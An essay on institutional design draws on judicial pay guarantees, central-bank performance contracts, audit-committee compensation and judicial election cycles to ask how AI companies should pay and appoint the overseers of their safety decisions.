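Within the European Union, citizens tend to see their courts as more independent in countries with fewer of the usual legal protections. Differences between legal systems do not explain this pattern, but trust may. Countries where people generally trust one another have more independent courts and also write fewer protections into law. Countries may adopt more protections because they trust their officials less, in which case the protections need not make courts less independent.

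Hayo and Voigt (2024), in *Judicial Independence*, are a little more hopeful about the law. They studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2018 and cited evidence that formal and actual independence are linked in the long run. But courts very often had less independence than the law gave them. The gap was smaller in countries with a free press, more democracy, and more people or bodies able to block a decision, and larger in corrupt countries.

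### Careful countries may write careful laws

A country that hates inflation may both keep prices stable and make its central bank independent, so the price stability in all these comparisons might have happened without the law. The economist Adam Posen developed this objection in the 1990s, notably in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995). Inflation erodes the value of what borrowers owe banks and other lenders, so lenders with political influence press for an independent central bank and defend it when it raises interest rates. Posen found that the strength of lenders' opposition to inflation predicted inflation, and that once he took account of it, the central bank's legal independence did not. A country that copied West Germany's law without having politically influential lenders might therefore gain very little.

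Cukierman and colleagues had already tried to separate cause from effect. They found that high turnover of central bank governors predicted higher inflation in the following decade, but also that high inflation predicted higher turnover, which suggests a vicious circle. They argued that inflation wasn't driving the laws themselves, because central bank charters change too rarely. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out Posen's explanation, because a powerful financial sector can also last for decades and influence both the law and inflation.

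Acemoglu and his co-authors compared the same countries before and after a reform, which removes the effect of any national trait that stays constant. But this method cannot rule out a change in public mood that leads to both the new law and stricter policy. Romelli found that reforms tend to follow high inflation, when voters may already want something done and inflation may be about to come down from its peak even without a reform.

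Isolating the effect of a single protection is even harder. A government that rewrites its central bank law can change the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the lending limits on the same day, so comparing countries cannot show with much confidence which change mattered. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, get closer by studying events instead of laws. They identify the politically motivated cases among 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000.

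Posen's objection applies at least as strongly to AI companies. Anthropic's founders set up the trust themselves because they were worried about safety. If the company has a better record than its competitors, the founders' caution might explain it, and a less cautious company that copied the trust agreement word for word might see no benefit.

Posen's argument also raises the question of who would defend an AI lab's overseers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back, and almost nobody with influence over the company sided with the directors. Employees who care about safety, large customers, or the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's Foundation could defend overseers the way Posen says banks defend central banks. A company that wants its overseers to last should probably give these groups a way to find out when someone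 is pressuring the overseers.

Researchers will also struggle to repeat these studies on AI companies, both because there are so few of them and because an overseer's success is hard to measure. In *Central Bank Independence*, Carolyn Wilkins (2026), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, contrasts monetary policy, where inflation figures arrive regularly, with the prevention of financial crises, where success often means that nothing happened and losses can take years to appear. An AI overseer's work is much more like preventing financial crises. If the director delays the launch and nobody uses the model to make a pathogen, the company still won't know whether the delay prevented anything.

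Outsiders could still track how a company treats its overseers, much as Feld and Voigt did for judges. They could record how long overseers serve, whether any leave before their terms end, whether fees and budgets keep up with inflation, and how often executives carry out a decision they opposed. Most of this would fit in a few pages of an annual report.

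## Does a guaranteed salary protect an overseer's judgment?

A salary guarantee only prevents cuts to nominal pay. Inflation can still greatly reduce what the salary buys, and the salary may have been low to begin with. An overseer can therefore have protection from cuts, protection from inflation or high pay without the other two.

Suppose the director with the deciding vote on the launch earns $200,000 a year, and her contract forbids the company to reduce this fee. The company never raises it. If prices rise by 3% a year, then after ten years her fee will buy only what $149,000 buys today ($200,000 divided by 1.03 ten times), a loss of about a quarter. Her fee would have to be almost $269,000 by then to keep up with prices. The yearly gaps between that rising fee and her fixed one add up to about $360,000 over the ten years.

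Even one missed increase is expensive, because every later rise starts from a lower base. If the company skips the first 3% rise but grants all the later ones, she loses $6,000 in the first year and almost $69,000 over ten years. An executive who wants to show displeasure can impose this loss just by leaving her fee off the agenda for a year.

### How Congress held back judges' raises

At the convention that wrote the US Constitution, James Madison wanted to bar Congress from raising judges' pay as well as cutting it. He feared that judges would defer to Congress whenever it was considering a raise, and he suggested tying their salaries to the price of wheat to protect them from inflation. Gouverneur Morris, another delegate, objected that the value of wheat could change too, and the convention left raises to Congress. The Supreme Court retold this debate in *United States v. Will* (1980),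 when deciding whether Congress could take back a raise it had already promised.

By then a formula gave federal judges, members of Congress and senior officials a cost-of-living raise every 1 October. Congress blocked or reduced the raise four years in a row, and a group of judges sued.

| Raise due | Size | When the president signed the law against it | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1976 | 4.8% | The same day, after the raise had taken effect | Judges |
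| 1 October 1977 | 7.1% | 11 July 1977 | Congress |
| 1 October 1978 | 5.5% | 30 September 1978 | Congress |
| 1 October 1979 | 12.9%, including the raise delayed from 1978 | 12 October 1979 | Judges |

The Court held that Congress could cancel a raise until it took effect, even on the last day, because until then the judges had only a formula for future raises. Once a raise took effect, it was part of their pay and the salary guarantee covered it. The government argued that the freezes were harmless because they also applied to officials in the other branches, but the Court found no exception in the Constitution for cuts that treat everyone alike.

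A footnote leaves open whether a law that does not directly cut judges' pay would be invalid if Congress passed it to influence them. A judge who doesn't get a raise after an unpopular ruling therefore can't be sure of a remedy, even with proof of that motive.

In 1989 Congress restricted federal judges' outside earnings and speaking fees, and in return promised them an automatic yearly salary adjustment. The adjustment equals the percentage rise in private-sector wages minus half a percentage point, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 5%. Outside income had been important to many judges. In 1987, 400 of the 935 federal judges reported income from teaching, speeches and other sources, and more than half of those 400 earned between $16,624 and $39,500 from it.

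Congress then blocked the adjustment in 1995, 1996, 1997 and 1999, while other federal employees received theirs. Six judges sued, and ten of the twelve members of a federal appeals court agreed with them in *Beer v. United States* (2012). The majority reasoned that the formula in *Will* had depended on officials' discretion, whereas the 1989 law made an exact promise in exchange for income that judges gave up, so Congress could withdraw it only for judges who took office later. The two dissenters thought *Will* had settled the matter because a future raise was not yet pay. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2013, as SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Beer* records.

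*Beer* gives judges no general right to pay that keeps up with inflation. The judges in that case won because Congress had written down a formula that left no room for discretion. If an AI company tells its overseers that it will "review fees each year in light of inflation", they are in roughly the same position as the judges who lost their raise in 1977. Even under the 1989 formula, a judge would fall almost 5% behind over ten years if wages and prices both rose by 3% a year, and a year of very high inflation would do more damage because of the 5% limit on raises.

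### Pay as a reprisal

A legislature that can't cut judges' pay can still give them a smaller raise than others get. The *Government Employees Salary Reform Act of 1964* raised the salaries of the Supreme Court's associate justices from $35,000 to $39,500, according to the statutory notes that CustomsMobile republishes. Other federal judges got a larger raise, and critics saw the difference as punishment. The figures alone can't establish the motive. But even if Congress meant to punish the justices, it didn't violate the plain words of the salary guarantee, because their pay went up.

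A company could do the same to a safety committee by raising the other directors' fees by more. If the committee's members got a 5% raise while their colleagues got 20%, they would find it hard to complain in public, but they would probably understand the message.

Hungary's government went further in 2010 and cut its central bank governor's pay in the middle of his term. Viktor Orbán's new government had been attacking the governor, András Simor, since the April elections. *Hungary cbank holds rates at 5.25 pct, as expected* (Szakacs and Dunai, 2010) reported Simor's warning in June that the planned cut would hurt the bank's independence. The bank left interest rates unchanged that day, though one decision can't show whether the threatened pay cut influenced it.

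The bill lowered Simor's salary by 75%, from about 8 million forints a month to 2 million. The law also based the pay of deputy governors and members of the monetary council, which makes policy, on the governor's salary, so the dispute with Simor reduced his colleagues' pay too.

The European Central Bank (ECB) had to give an opinion on the bill and adopted one on 12 July. It said that the government could not change the terms of officials already in office, and that the law should apply only to future appointments. Hungary Around the Clock's *ECB Warns Hungarian Gov't Against Cutting MNB Salaries* (2010) reported that the ECB also complained about the timetable, because it had received the plans on 1 July and the government expected to have the law in place by 19 July.

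The cabinet went ahead with the cut, which capped pay at ten times the average gross wage (boon.hu, 2010). Its spokesman said the cut did not affect the bank's independence because it applied to the whole public sector, according to XpatLoop's *Hungarian Cabinet Rejects ECB Warning Over MNB Pay Cuts* (2010). Simor disputed that the cap was general. *Governor Simor’s letter to the Prime Minister* (2012) pointed out that the central bank was a state-owned limited company and that the cap did not apply to senior officers of other state-owned companies or banks.

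There were other reasons to suspect a reprisal. Expatica reported that Orbán had often clashed with the bank over policy and wanted to reduce Simor's power to appoint members of the monetary council. Still, a government that sincerely wanted to save money might also have started with some of its best-paid officials. An outsider would have found it very difficult to tell the two motives apart, which is a good reason for a rule that doesn't depend on motive.

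The ECB's opinion did not stop the cut, which took effect in September 2010. Pressure on Hungary grew when it asked the International Monetary Fund and the EU for a loan, because both wanted it to respect the central bank's independence first. The European Commission also opened legal proceedings in January 2012. By that spring, the only issue left was the pay of the sitting governor and his deputies, according to the Hungarian Ministry for National Economy's *The Government is committed to resolve all issues raised* (2012). Simor offered to work for one forint a month until his term ended in March 2013 if parliament fixed the law.

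The Commission closed the case in July 2012, after parliament had amended the central bank law (EUbusiness, *EU closes Hungary central bank infringement case*, 2012). Almost two years had passed since the cut. An overseer in a company is unlikely to have an international lender on her side, and her company could launch several new models in two years.

Parliament later raised the governor's pay from a maximum of 2.5 million forints a month to a fixed 5 million. By then the governor was György Matolcsy, formerly Orbán's economy minister. Daily News Hungary's *Parliament passes National Bank bill* reported that a member of the governing party had introduced the bill one day before the vote and said that the bank's leaders had been the worst paid in the EU. That may have been a fair reason. But a government that can cut a critic's salary and double a friendlier governor's can use both cuts and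 raises to influence governors, and a rule against cuts would still allow it to use raises.

### Cuts that apply to everyone

The US Supreme Court rejected a defence like Hungary's in *Will*. Canada first sends the question to an independent commission, and the EU's highest court largely accepts the defence when the officials are judges.

In the 1990s Prince Edward Island, a Canadian province, cut the pay of public employees earning more than $28,000 by 7.5%, including three provincial judges, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference Re Remuneration of Judges of the Provincial Court (P.E.I.)*. Manitoba and Alberta had also cut their judges' pay without consulting them first, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Judges' Salaries (Reference)*. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that the island's legislature could not lower, raise or otherwise adjust judges' pay without first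 going to an "independent, effective, and objective" commission, even if a cut was part of a general savings plan.

Canada's rule also covers raises, so it addresses Madison's worry better than the US Constitution. But the commission can only recommend salaries, and the court held in 2005 that a government may pay less than the recommended amount if it can justify it. In 2006 a Conservative government reduced a 10.5% raise that its Liberal predecessor had supported in principle, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Judges Will Also Suffer from the Troubled Economic Times* (2009). A commission can make a reprisal slower and easier to notice, but a determined government can still refuse a raise.

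The Court of Justice of the European Union was more permissive in 2018, in a case that a Portuguese judges' association brought over a temporary pay cut. It accepted that a government could cut judges' pay to reduce an excessive deficit, as long as the cut also applied to public employees more widely.

The court developed this rule in *Sąd Rejonowy w Białymstoku* (2025), which concerned Poland and Lithuania. Polish law tied judges' salaries to the national average wage in the previous year. The government used an older figure for 2021 and another old figure plus 26 zlotys for 2022, and parliament chose a number for 2023. At one judge's request, the court that employed him calculated that he had lost 10,000 zlotys over seven months, or roughly 8.5% of what the formula would have given him. In Lithuania, where parliament sets a base rate each year, a local court found that a regional judge's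 pay was 3.2% lower in 2021 than in 2008 after a tax reform, even before counting inflation.

The EU court allowed governments and parliaments to set judges' pay, but only under legal rules that are objective, foreseeable, stable and transparent. A freeze or cut needs a reason in the public interest, must be proportionate and temporary, and normally may not target judges alone. Judges must also be able to challenge it in court. According to the court's press release, both countries seemed on a first look to meet these conditions, but the national courts had to check.

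A few months later, in *RL and Others v Curtea de Apel Bucureşti* (2025), the court held that a country may also reduce judges' pay permanently to improve its finances, provided that the remaining pay is enough to keep them independent. Romania had suspended judges' retirement payment, worth seven months' salary, for thirteen years and then abolished it.

Taxes can also reduce the value of a guaranteed salary. The Heritage Foundation's *Judicial Compensation Clause* explains that in 2001 the US Supreme Court let Congress apply a general tax to judges already in office, but not a Social Security tax that most federal employees could avoid and judges could not. A company might similarly keep an overseer's fee the same but make her pay for her own travel or insurance.

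The stricter American rule seems better for a company. A large AI company saves almost nothing by cutting the fees of five trustees, so it gives up very little by promising never to do it. A government has a stronger case for keeping that option, because judges should arguably share the burden when it cuts teachers' and nurses' pay. The company's promise would be worth less if the company ran out of money, but it could pay each term's fees in advance into an account that someone else controls.

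### Does higher pay make an overseer harder to influence?

The EU court held that judges' pay must be high enough to protect them from pressure and corruption, and suggested comparing it with the national average wage. The court did not require governments to match what private lawyers earn. The Lithuanian judges had complained that they earned about €20 an hour, while the official guidelines on lawyers' fees allowed almost €180.

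US judges have made the same complaint. Chief Justice John Roberts called their pay a "constitutional crisis" when district judges earned $169,300 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Salary*. He noted that the real incomes of lawyers and law professors kept rising while judges' salaries stagnated or fell. His argument is mainly about recruiting and keeping judges. Low pay can drive good candidates to law firms without making the judges who do serve easier to influence.

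Low pay could affect independence by leading overseers to seek outside income. A congressional task force found that officials in the 1980s relied more on speaking fees because Congress kept refusing them the recommended raises. A judge who depends on such fees may be influenced by whoever pays them. Similarly, a trustee who is paid little may take consulting work from companies that buy from the AI lab or invest in it.

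High pay gives executives more power over an overseer if they can withdraw it, because she has more to lose. When the pay is guaranteed, the amount matters less to her independence and more to recruitment. Generous pay therefore makes most sense with a firm guarantee.

The evidence that a guaranteed salary protects judgment is thin. The court cases establish what governments may do to judges' pay, but they don't measure how judges ruled before and after a change in pay. All federal judges with life tenure have the same constitutional salary guarantee, so comparing them can't show its effect. Feld and Voigt's results on pay and economic growth don't isolate the guarantee either, because growth is a very indirect measure of how judges decide and countries differ in many ways besides pay. Hamilton's claim about power over a person's subsistence is plausible, but these studies don't test it directly.

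### Writing a trustee's fee

If executives set trustees' fees, they have the kind of power Hamilton feared. If trustees set their own fees, they may overpay themselves and lose the public trust they will need in a dispute with the company. A small outside panel, like a Canadian pay commission, could avoid both problems. The panel should decide on raises as well as cuts, and its decisions should be binding, since the company could easily ignore a recommendation.

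The agreement should also contain an exact inflation formula. The ECB's principle that changes apply only to future appointments is a sensible addition, but the guarantee has to cover renewals too. If each renewal counted as a new appointment, the company could offer a trustee with a one-year term a smaller fee when that term ended.

The guarantee should cover every payment, including fees for committee work and extra projects. Otherwise the company could keep the basic fee constant and take away the rest. (Payment in shares or for results raises separate problems.) A trustee also needs somewhere to enforce the guarantee. In *Will* the justices had to rule on their own salaries, under an old principle that a judge with an interest may decide a case if nobody else can. A company can do better by naming an independent arbitrator before any dispute arises.

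Even a careful agreement will protect some trustees more than others. A $300,000 fee would make up 60% of the income of a professor with a $200,000 salary, but only 15% of the income of someone who receives $1.7 million a year from investments. If the company didn't renew their terms, the professor might have to sell her house, while the investor would hardly notice the loss. Choosing only rich trustees would be a poor solution, since many people who understand AI safety are academics or work for nonprofits. The company could instead offer a smaller fee, or promise to keep paying it for a year after a trustee leaves, so that trustees can vote without worrying about how they'll pay next month's mortgage.

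## Should an overseer's pay depend on results?

An overseer with a guaranteed salary earns the same whether she does the job well or badly. In the 1990s several economists proposed that central bankers' pay should fall as inflation rose. One of them, Christopher Waller, thought such performance contracts could become "the foundation for the design of central banks in the 21st century", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Want Central Bankers to "Do the Right Thing"?* (1995). He conceded that politics might get in the way.

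### The inflation bias

Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based partly on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises. A central bank can therefore raise output for a while by surprising people with inflation. *Monetary Policy Delegation, Contract Costs, and Contract Targets* (Chortareas and Miller, 2000) recounts how Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983, showed that the temptation to do this leads to higher inflation.

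Let x be inflation minus the official target, and let e be the inflation that people expect, also measured from the target. Output rises above its normal level by a(x − e), so each point of surprise inflation adds a points of output. The policymaker wants output to be k points above normal, perhaps because unemployment seems too high even in ordinary times, and tries to minimise this cost:

½x² + ½λ(a(x − e) − k)²

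The first term is the cost of missing the inflation target, and the second is the cost of missing the output goal. λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. When the policymaker acts, firms and workers have already fixed their wages, so e can't change. The policymaker does best by raising inflation until a little more of it would add as much to the first cost as it takes off the second:

x = aλ(k − a(x − e))

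But people can predict this choice, so they expect it, and e equals x. With no surprise, output stays at its normal level, and the equation becomes x = aλk. Economists call this excess the inflation bias.

Suppose the target is 2%, a is 1, λ is 0.5 and k is 4. If people believed in the target, the policymaker would do best to raise inflation to about 3.3%. That would lift output by 1.3 points and reduce the total loss from 4 to about 2.7. People would therefore be wrong to believe in the target. If they expected 3.3% instead, the policymaker would choose about 3.8%. Expected and actual inflation are equal only at 4%. The loss there is 6, so the policymaker would have done better to find a way to keep the original promise, which would have held the loss to 4.

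An AI company could face the same problem. Suppose it promises to delay any model that fails its safety tests, and regulators leave it alone because they believe the promise. The company can then gain by launching a model that failed. Regulators who foresee this won't believe the promise, and may impose strict rules even on a company that meant to keep it.

### A stricter governor or a fine

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a governor who cares less about output than society does. If the governor's weight on output (λ) is 0.25 rather than 0.5, the inflation bias falls from two points to one. A governor who doesn't care about output at all would remove it.

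The disadvantage appears when a shock hits the economy. Suppose a jump in oil prices would reduce output by 3 points if inflation stayed where people expected it. A governor with society's λ of 0.5 would let inflation rise by an extra point, which would limit the fall in output to 2 points. A stricter governor would allow less inflation and a deeper recession. Rogoff concluded that the ideal governor gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

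Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, kept the governor's preferences as they were and changed the pay. In the model, the governor's pay should fall by aλk for each point of inflation, which is 2 in the example. The fine adds a term to the governor's choice:

x = aλ(k − a(x − e)) − aλk

The two terms with k cancel, leaving x = −a²λ(x − e). When people correctly predict inflation, x − e is zero, so x is zero and inflation is on target. At that point, the extra output from a little more inflation is worth 2 per point to the governor, and the fine takes away the same amount. The fine per point is the same in good and bad times, so the governor still responds to an oil shock as society would want.

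| Governor | Usual inflation above target | Extra inflation after the oil shock | Fall in output after the oil shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's priorities (λ = 0.5) | 2 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| Stricter (λ = 0.25) | 1 point | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Cares only about inflation (λ = 0) | None | None | 3 points |
| Shares society's priorities and pays Walsh's fine | None | 1 point | 2 points |

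The fine works only if the governor cares about money. Under Chortareas and Miller's formula, a governor who cares half as much about pay needs a fine twice as large, and one who doesn't care about pay produces the full bias, even if they are public-spirited. Chortareas and Miller also found that a government that dislikes paying for the contract would set the fine too low, leaving up to half the bias.

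The same result is possible without money. Telling the governor to aim for 0% instead of 2% changes the loss from missing the target to ½(x + 2)², or ½x² + 2x + 2. The middle term is Walsh's fine. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Svensson (1995) thought that inflation targets would be much easier to introduce than contracts, although inflation might exceed the targets on average.

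For AI safety, Rogoff's remedy would mean choosing overseers who worry more about safety than shareholders do. They would resist a risky launch, but they might also hold back a model that helps hospitals detect outbreaks. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer (1994) raised a similar worry about central banking. They noted that Germany's central bank had presided over two big recessions since 1980 to keep inflation low, and doubted that other countries should copy it.

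### New Zealand came close to a contract

New Zealand's 1989 law made stable prices the central bank's main task and made the governor personally responsible for it. The governor and the finance minister publicly agreed on a target, initially 0–2% inflation, with exceptions for events such as tax changes and natural disasters. The governor could lose the job for "inadequate performance". Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, considered this the reform that most resembled a performance contract.

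However, the penalty was dismissal rather than a fine. In *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (1995), Walsh found that the law had essentially the structure of an ideal dismissal rule, except that the government could renegotiate the target and so had a reason to set the limit too high. The history *Transparent Monetary Policy* instead describes the law as a way of hiring an inflation-averse governor, which is closer to Rogoff's remedy.

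New Zealand considered linking its central bank governor's pay to inflation, so that it would fall automatically when inflation rose, but decided against it. Bringing inflation down tends to raise unemployment for a while, so under such a link Donald Brash, the governor at the time, might have received a six-figure bonus just as unemployment peaked. Many people still thought his pay worked this way. Brash told Levy (1999), in *Interview with Donald Brash*, that even a French school exam had apparently assumed it.

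The dismissal rule faced its first test when inflation reached 2.2% in the year to June 1995, after bad weather raised fruit and vegetable prices by about 40% in a month. The minister asked the bank's outside directors whether Brash's performance had been adequate. They considered how he had made his decisions as well as the inflation figure. He kept his job, but they recommended lower pay for him than they might otherwise have.

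It is hard to tell how much the law achieved. Inflation fell a great deal, but Walsh reported that people's expectations of inflation fell only afterwards, whereas in the model a credible contract should lower them first. He also cited evidence that the public's expectations moved closer to the bank's forecasts after the reform. The bank had tried to redefine the measure of inflation to stay within the target, and he worried that this could weaken accountability.

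The New Zealand Treasury's *Reserve Bank Act review* (2018) proposed adding employment to the bank's objective and giving the decisions to a committee, and parliament amended the law that December. A fine based on one number and one person's performance would suit a committee with a broader objective much less well.

### Who would collect the fine?

Bennett McCallum pointed out that once firms and workers have fixed their wages, the government, like the governor, is tempted by surprise inflation, so it has little reason to fine a governor who delivers it. Contracts therefore "merely relocate" the problem, as McCallum (1995) put it in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*. He also doubted that central banks needed such a contract, because a bank that understands the problem can simply decline to create surprise inflation.

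Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, who had extended Walsh's contract, replied that changing the arrangement only has to be difficult until the existing wage agreements run out, according to Rotondi (2000) in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*. Walsh suggested making changes harder by requiring a supermajority, or just a public announcement. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argued that political institutions can slow a renegotiation, make it less rewarding or prevent it, and gave the European Central Bank as an example of a credible arrangement.

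Jensen (1997), in an earlier paper also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, added the government's dislike of changing the contract to the model. If the government disliked changing the fine by one point as much as missing the inflation target by one point, about 0.6 points of the example's original two-point bias would remain. The bias would disappear entirely only if the government's dislike of changing the fine were infinite.

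Jensen also found that when the same situation recurs every year, a contract that is hard to change gives the government less reason to keep its word. A government that breaks its word loses people's trust, but the contract keeps inflation fairly low even then. With the same numbers, the government would keep its word only if it valued next year's results at 87% or more of this year's, compared with 67% if it ran monetary policy itself. Rotondi replied that a governor with a personal reputation for low inflation also restrains the government, so the contract has to be hard but not impossible to change.

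McCallum's objection is more serious for a company, because a board can often change a contract in one private meeting. Executives who wanted a launch would have no reason to fine the overseer who approved it, and if someone else fined her, they could make up her loss with a consulting fee. An outside party would have to hold the money and decide on the fine, and the contract would have to forbid other payments to her.

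### Safety has no monthly figure

Walsh thought that strong incentives suit long-run inflation because it is easy to measure, but that weak ones are better when performance is hard to measure and the official must balance several goals. An overseer's performance is harder to measure than inflation, because inflation figures are published every month, while her entire term could pass without a disaster whatever she decided.

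Suppose a director approves the launch of the model that sometimes helps users make a pathogen, without waiting for the three-month fix. Suppose this raises the chance of a serious attack over the next five years from 0.1% to 1.1%. If an attack could kill thousands of people, approving the launch would be reckless. But there is still a 98.9% chance of no attack, so the director would almost certainly receive any bonus for avoiding disasters.

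If the company instead rewarded something it can count, a director could raise her pay without making its models safer. A director who earns more when fewer incidents are reported has a reason not to look for them, and one who earns more for each blocked launch may block harmless models. If her pay depended on the company's safety scores, she could approve easier tests, much as New Zealand's central bank tried to change its measure of inflation.

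### Evidence from directors who check the accounts

The closest evidence on overseers owning shares comes from audit committees, the groups of directors who hire a company's outside auditors and supervise its financial reports. Their members may have to side with an auditor against the chief executive, and correcting the reports can lower the share price.

*Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009) describes an experiment in which participants acted as audit-committee members and received either cash or rewards that worked like shares. Those paid in cash were the most objective. Participants whose rewards depended on current shareholders' wealth biased reports in favour of those shareholders, at the expense of future ones. Participants whose rewards depended on future shareholders favoured them instead. Making overseers hold their shares for longer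 might therefore change the bias without removing it.

Studies of real companies mostly suggest the same thing. Archambeault and colleagues (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, compared 153 companies that had to correct their accounts with 153 that did not. Both short-term and long-term stock options, which pay off if the share price rises, were associated with more corrections. The researchers had expected this for short-term options, but had expected long-term options to be associated with fewer corrections.

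Liu, Lobo and Yu (2021), in *Is Audit Committee Equity Compensation Related to Audit Fees?*, studied 3,685 company-years between 2007 and 2015. Companies that paid more of their audit committee's compensation in shares and options spent less on the audit. An increase of ten percentage points in the proportion paid this way was associated with an estimated $30,000 less in audit fees. These companies' earnings figures were also less reliable, which suggests that the lower fees didn't simply reflect good bargaining. The link with audit fees disappeared at companies that faced a high risk of lawsuits or had many accounting experts on the committee, so other pressures can apparently offset the effect of paying in shares and options.

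Some evidence favours equity pay. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Sengupta and Zhang that linked equity pay to better disclosure. *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* (2012) reports an experiment in which 56 experienced audit committee members were more likely to support the auditor against management when their pay included long-term options. The whole effect came from a stronger sense that ignoring the auditor would be unfair to shareholders.

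That result probably does not carry over to AI safety. False accounts harm shareholders, so an audit committee member who identifies with shareholders has a reason to be strict. But most victims of a pathogen would not own shares in the company, and a director who felt loyal to shareholders might want the launch even more.

### A flat fee, shares or deferred pay?

Anthropic bars the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust from holding its shares, while directors at other companies usually hold shares in the company they oversee. Suppose the director with the deciding vote owns $1 million in shares, and launching without delay would raise their price by 3% but add one percentage point to the risk of an attack. She would gain $30,000 from the higher price. Even if an attack made the shares worthless, the added risk would cost her only $10,000 on average. Shares cannot fall below zero, however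 many people an attack kills, so her possible loss doesn't reflect most of the harm.

A company could instead hold back part of her fee for several years and cancel it after a serious incident. The table compares the three kinds of pay for the launch in the example, with $600,000 held back in the third case.

| Kind of pay | Her gain from launching now | Her average loss from the extra risk | Main weakness |
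|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | None | None | Does not reward hard work |
| $1 million in shares | $30,000 | $10,000 | Favours the launch |
| $600,000 in deferred pay | None | $6,000 | Someone has to decide what counts as a serious incident |

Deferred pay gives the director an incentive to block unsafe launches, but a small one. If she also owned the shares, the company would have to hold back more than $2 million to cancel their effect. A very large deferred sum might lead her to reject useful models to protect it, or to keep quiet about an incident that would cost her the payment. She could also lose the money over a launch she had voted against, unless the contract protected directors who opposed it.

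Deferred pay can undermine an overseer's financial independence, because whoever decides whether an incident is serious enough to withhold that pay can also cut her income in response to her decisions. An outside panel could decide instead and examine her reasoning as well as the outcome, as Brash's directors did. But years after her vote, the panel would find it hard to distinguish bad judgment from bad luck.

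A flat cash fee with no shares is the best of the three options for an overseer. Walsh's fine corrects a temptation that a central bank governor already has, but a company can avoid creating much of that temptation by not giving its overseers shares. Deferred pay suits executives better, because they usually have large shareholdings to offset and don't need to be independent of the company. A flat fee gives a lazy overseer no reason to work harder, so the company should publish how many meetings each overseer attends and which safety tests she asks for.

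## Do long terms change how overseers decide?

A flat fee protects an overseer's income only until her term ends. If she wants another term, she has to think about how her votes look to the people who decide on renewal. They may well have forgotten an unpopular vote from her first year by the time they decide, but one in her last year could lose her the post. Her decisions are therefore likely to move closer to the wishes of whoever reappoints her as her term runs out, unless she cannot serve again.

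Researchers can test both predictions in American state courts, because most state judges serve fixed terms and states differ in who can renew them. The prospect of reappointment seems to change some judges' decisions, usually by a modest amount, and a ten-year term does not prevent this.

### Longer sentences before an election

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, argued that voters know almost nothing about most trial judges, so a single publicised case can decide an election. Usually the judge in that case will have seemed too lenient, because a released offender who commits another crime makes the news, while prisoners' complaints about long sentences are too common to stand out. Huber and Gordon therefore predicted that judges would become harsher as an election approached, whatever their own views.

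Huber and Gordon tested whether judges sentence more harshly as a vote approaches, using 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, robbery and rape in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there serve ten-year terms, then face a yes-or-no vote with no opposing candidate. Huber and Gordon accounted for the crime, the defendant's record and the state's sentencing guidelines, and compared each judge's early sentences with their later ones. Sentences just before the vote were roughly three to four months longer than at the start of a term, when the median sentence was about a year. They estimated that the judges' wish to stay in office added between 1,818 and 2,705 years of prison across these cases.

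An overseer at an AI company faces a similar imbalance, but it pushes her towards leniency. Everyone can see the lost sales if she blocks a launch, while a risky launch she approves probably won't cause a disaster before her renewal comes up.

Judges rarely lose retention elections. Ballotpedia counts only nine state supreme court justices who have lost one since 1990 (*Only nine state supreme court justices have lost retention elections since 1990*). But as Huber and Gordon pointed out, judges who always win could be completely independent or completely obedient. Similarly, if a company truthfully reported that it had never refused to renew an overseer, that would not show whether its overseers were independent.

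Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found the same pattern in Washington State, where judges face election every four years. They studied 18,447 sentences for murder, rape, robbery and assault between 1995 and 2006. Sentences were 6.8 months longer at the end of a judge's term than at the beginning, a difference of about 10% of the average sentence.

The evidence that elections caused the difference is unusually strong. Retiring judges did not show the pattern in their final term, although they had in earlier terms. Sentences for less serious crimes, which voters probably notice less, did not change significantly either. Most judges never faced an opponent, and their harsher sentencing ended in late July, when the deadline for challengers passed, rather than at the November election.

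Most of the extra prison time came from sentences above the range in the state's guidelines. When Berdejó and Yuchtman capped those sentences at the top of the range in their analysis, the effect nearly vanished. So a charter clause that bans the launch of models that fail a specified test would help here too, because it leaves less to the judgment of an overseer whose term is about to end.

The effect in Pennsylvania was smaller than in Washington when measured in months, but at least as large relative to the usual sentence, even though Pennsylvania judges' terms are more than twice as long. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different crimes and laws, but it suggests that longer terms make periods of pressure less frequent without weakening the pressure.

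Not every state shows the pattern. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected data from ten states and found it only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, the three states earlier researchers had examined. They could rule it out in Georgia, Kentucky and Minnesota, while the results for Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were unclear. In Virginia, where judges do not face voters and almost always win reappointment, they found no significant change. The differences between states were best explained by how competitive judicial elections were, measured by the number of campaign donors and the share of incumbents with a challenger. Ten states are too few to be sure of this. But it makes sense that a renewal everyone regards as a formality would put little pressure on the person seeking it, at least until the first serious dispute.

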